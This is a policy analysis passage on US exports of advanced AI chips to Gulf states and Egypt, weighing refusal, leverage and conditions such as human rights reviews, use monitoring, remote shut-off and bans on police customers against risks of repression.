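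The United States keeps some control over exported chips, since a data centre needs repairs, software updates and eventually newer chips. But an owner can keep using the chips it already has, perhaps for years. Under the Qatari agreement, two-thirds of the chips would be in buildings that American companies operate, where the United States would keep more control. The rest would belong to the national company.

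Buyers understand the risk of lock-in, and some ask for protection against it. One option is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. IFP recommends offering it to governments that worry about foreign access. It would protect hospital records from American spies, but also stop an American cloud company from seeing that the buyer's intelligence agency was processing intercepted calls.

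Suppliers with leverage also may not use it to help prisoners or journalists. Israel could make Saudi Arabia's Pegasus system fail, but its prime minister had it restored. The United States mostly waived its human rights conditions on aid to Egypt. In both cases the supplier wanted something else more. Washington is much more clearly willing to use pressure over China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. The United States could use any of these penalties against a government that turned American chips on its critics, but the rule concerns only access by American adversaries.

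Supporters of exports also expect to gain influence without making threats. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards spread along with American technology and will determine whose values prevail. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of international trade, spoke in April of building the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values", according to an International Trade Administration press release. The only standards named in the call for proposals are for cybersecurity. They would help protect a ministry's files on dissidents from hackers, but they would not stop the ministry from using the system to find the owner of an anonymous account.

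### Which sales a refusal can affect

Refusing to sell has the least effect where the technology is most directly linked to repression, because many suppliers offer the cameras, facial recognition and open models that police use to find people. An American company may still have a good moral reason not to sell a face-matching system to a secret police force, even though the police will probably get one from another supplier.

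Refusing large orders of advanced chips would have more effect, though mainly on ambitions that are not in themselves repressive. The substitution argument overlooks the bargain this makes possible. Washington could sell a government chips that it badly wants and can't replace, on the condition that it changes unrelated conduct, for example by releasing a prisoner or ending the use of spyware against exiles. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". That article was about China and American market share, but the same method could serve other aims.

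Such a bargain would have drawbacks. Carnegie warns that excessive control would shut American companies out of important markets and could weaken the American lead in AI. A government might also release one prisoner, take the chips and arrest someone else. But the supplier could at least check whether its condition had been met, because a prisoner's release is publicly visible.

CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, proposed that the government fund only strategically important exports that the market would not deliver by itself. If an export meets that condition, American taxpayers' money causes the sale, so officials cannot claim that the buyer would have got the same American product anyway. Their remaining excuse is that China would have provided something similar.

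### Conditions aimed at repression

A supplier that decides to sell can attach conditions, including four that would address how a buyer treats its own people. Each of the four has a rough precedent in existing rules.

| Condition | Nearest precedent | What it could detect | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights review before a sale | EU controls on cyber-surveillance; American licensing policy since 2020 | A government's past abuses | Licensing officials |
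| Monitoring of use | Customer checks in the November 2026 rule | Police or spy agencies renting compute | Cloud companies, then BIS |
| Remote shut-off | Israel's control over Pegasus | Nothing by itself | The supplier or its government |
| Ban on police customers | American controls on police equipment | Direct sales to police | Exporters, then BIS |

The European Union has required reviews of some surveillance exports since 2021. Its regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, requires a licence even for a surveillance product that is not on the control list if the authorities tell the exporter that the product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it.

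The regulation covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. That includes spyware, but often not a street camera in plain view, and not a general-purpose AI chip. The European Commission's 2024 guidance says that facial recognition may fall under the rule in some circumstances. To cover data centres, Europe would have to consider the buyer and its plans instead of the product's design, as American licensing officials have been able to do since 2020.

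Member states also enforce the regulation unevenly, because each issues its own licences. In 2022 Greece acknowledged that it had licensed the export of Predator, a rival of Pegasus, to Madagascar. This kind of review depends on officials being willing to refuse, and they can only judge what a government has already done. The records of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt are long enough to make the risk plain. It would be harder to decide what to do about a hospital system or a university cluster in a country with such a record.

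Under the November 2026 rule, data centres and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are, including whether Chinese companies own them indirectly. The same checks could show that a customer is an interior ministry or a company working for one. The rule also exempts chips used for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. BIS has therefore already written a rule that depends on how customers use computing power, which would be a precedent for a rule about police surveillance.

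Cloud companies would have to do most of this work, reporting on paying customers who can expel them from the country. They could count the chips that an agency rents and might recognise work that suggests video analysis, but confidential computing would hide the data. If the agency owned the chips, or rented them from a state company, the American government would depend on the owner's honesty unless it had the right to send inspectors.

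A cloud provider can close an account, as Microsoft partly did to an Israeli intelligence unit, but remotely shutting off chips in a customer's own building would require a built-in mechanism. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. About a week earlier, Chinese regulators had questioned the company over suspected backdoors, so even the suspicion of a shut-off mechanism could help a rival's sales. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. That could reveal smuggling to China, but not how the Saudi government used chips that stayed in Riyadh.

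Shutting off a national data centre would also stop the hospitals, banks and airlines that use it, so a government could reasonably doubt that Washington would do it over a jailed blogger. A threat to withdraw one agency's access is more believable, but it requires a system that keeps that agency's work separate. A cloud company can arrange this more easily before the sale than after a scandal.

American export controls on police equipment already have special rules for some buyers and goods. In July 2024 the Biden administration proposed also requiring licences for facial recognition systems designed to scan crowds, and for a wide range of goods going to foreign police and security services. The limits on security services would have applied only to countries under an American arms embargo, so they would not have covered the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Egypt. The administration left office before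 making the proposal final.

An exporter could easily follow a ban that did include those countries when a police force signs the contract. Following it would be harder when the buyer is a data authority that also serves the police, or a cloud company whose chairman runs national security. BIS could ask for records or send its officer in the UAE to inspect, but that officer works with the local authorities. Emirati officials have reason to help Americans catch someone smuggling chips to China, since they could lose their own supply over a scandal, but they have little reason to help Americans investigate the Emirati police.
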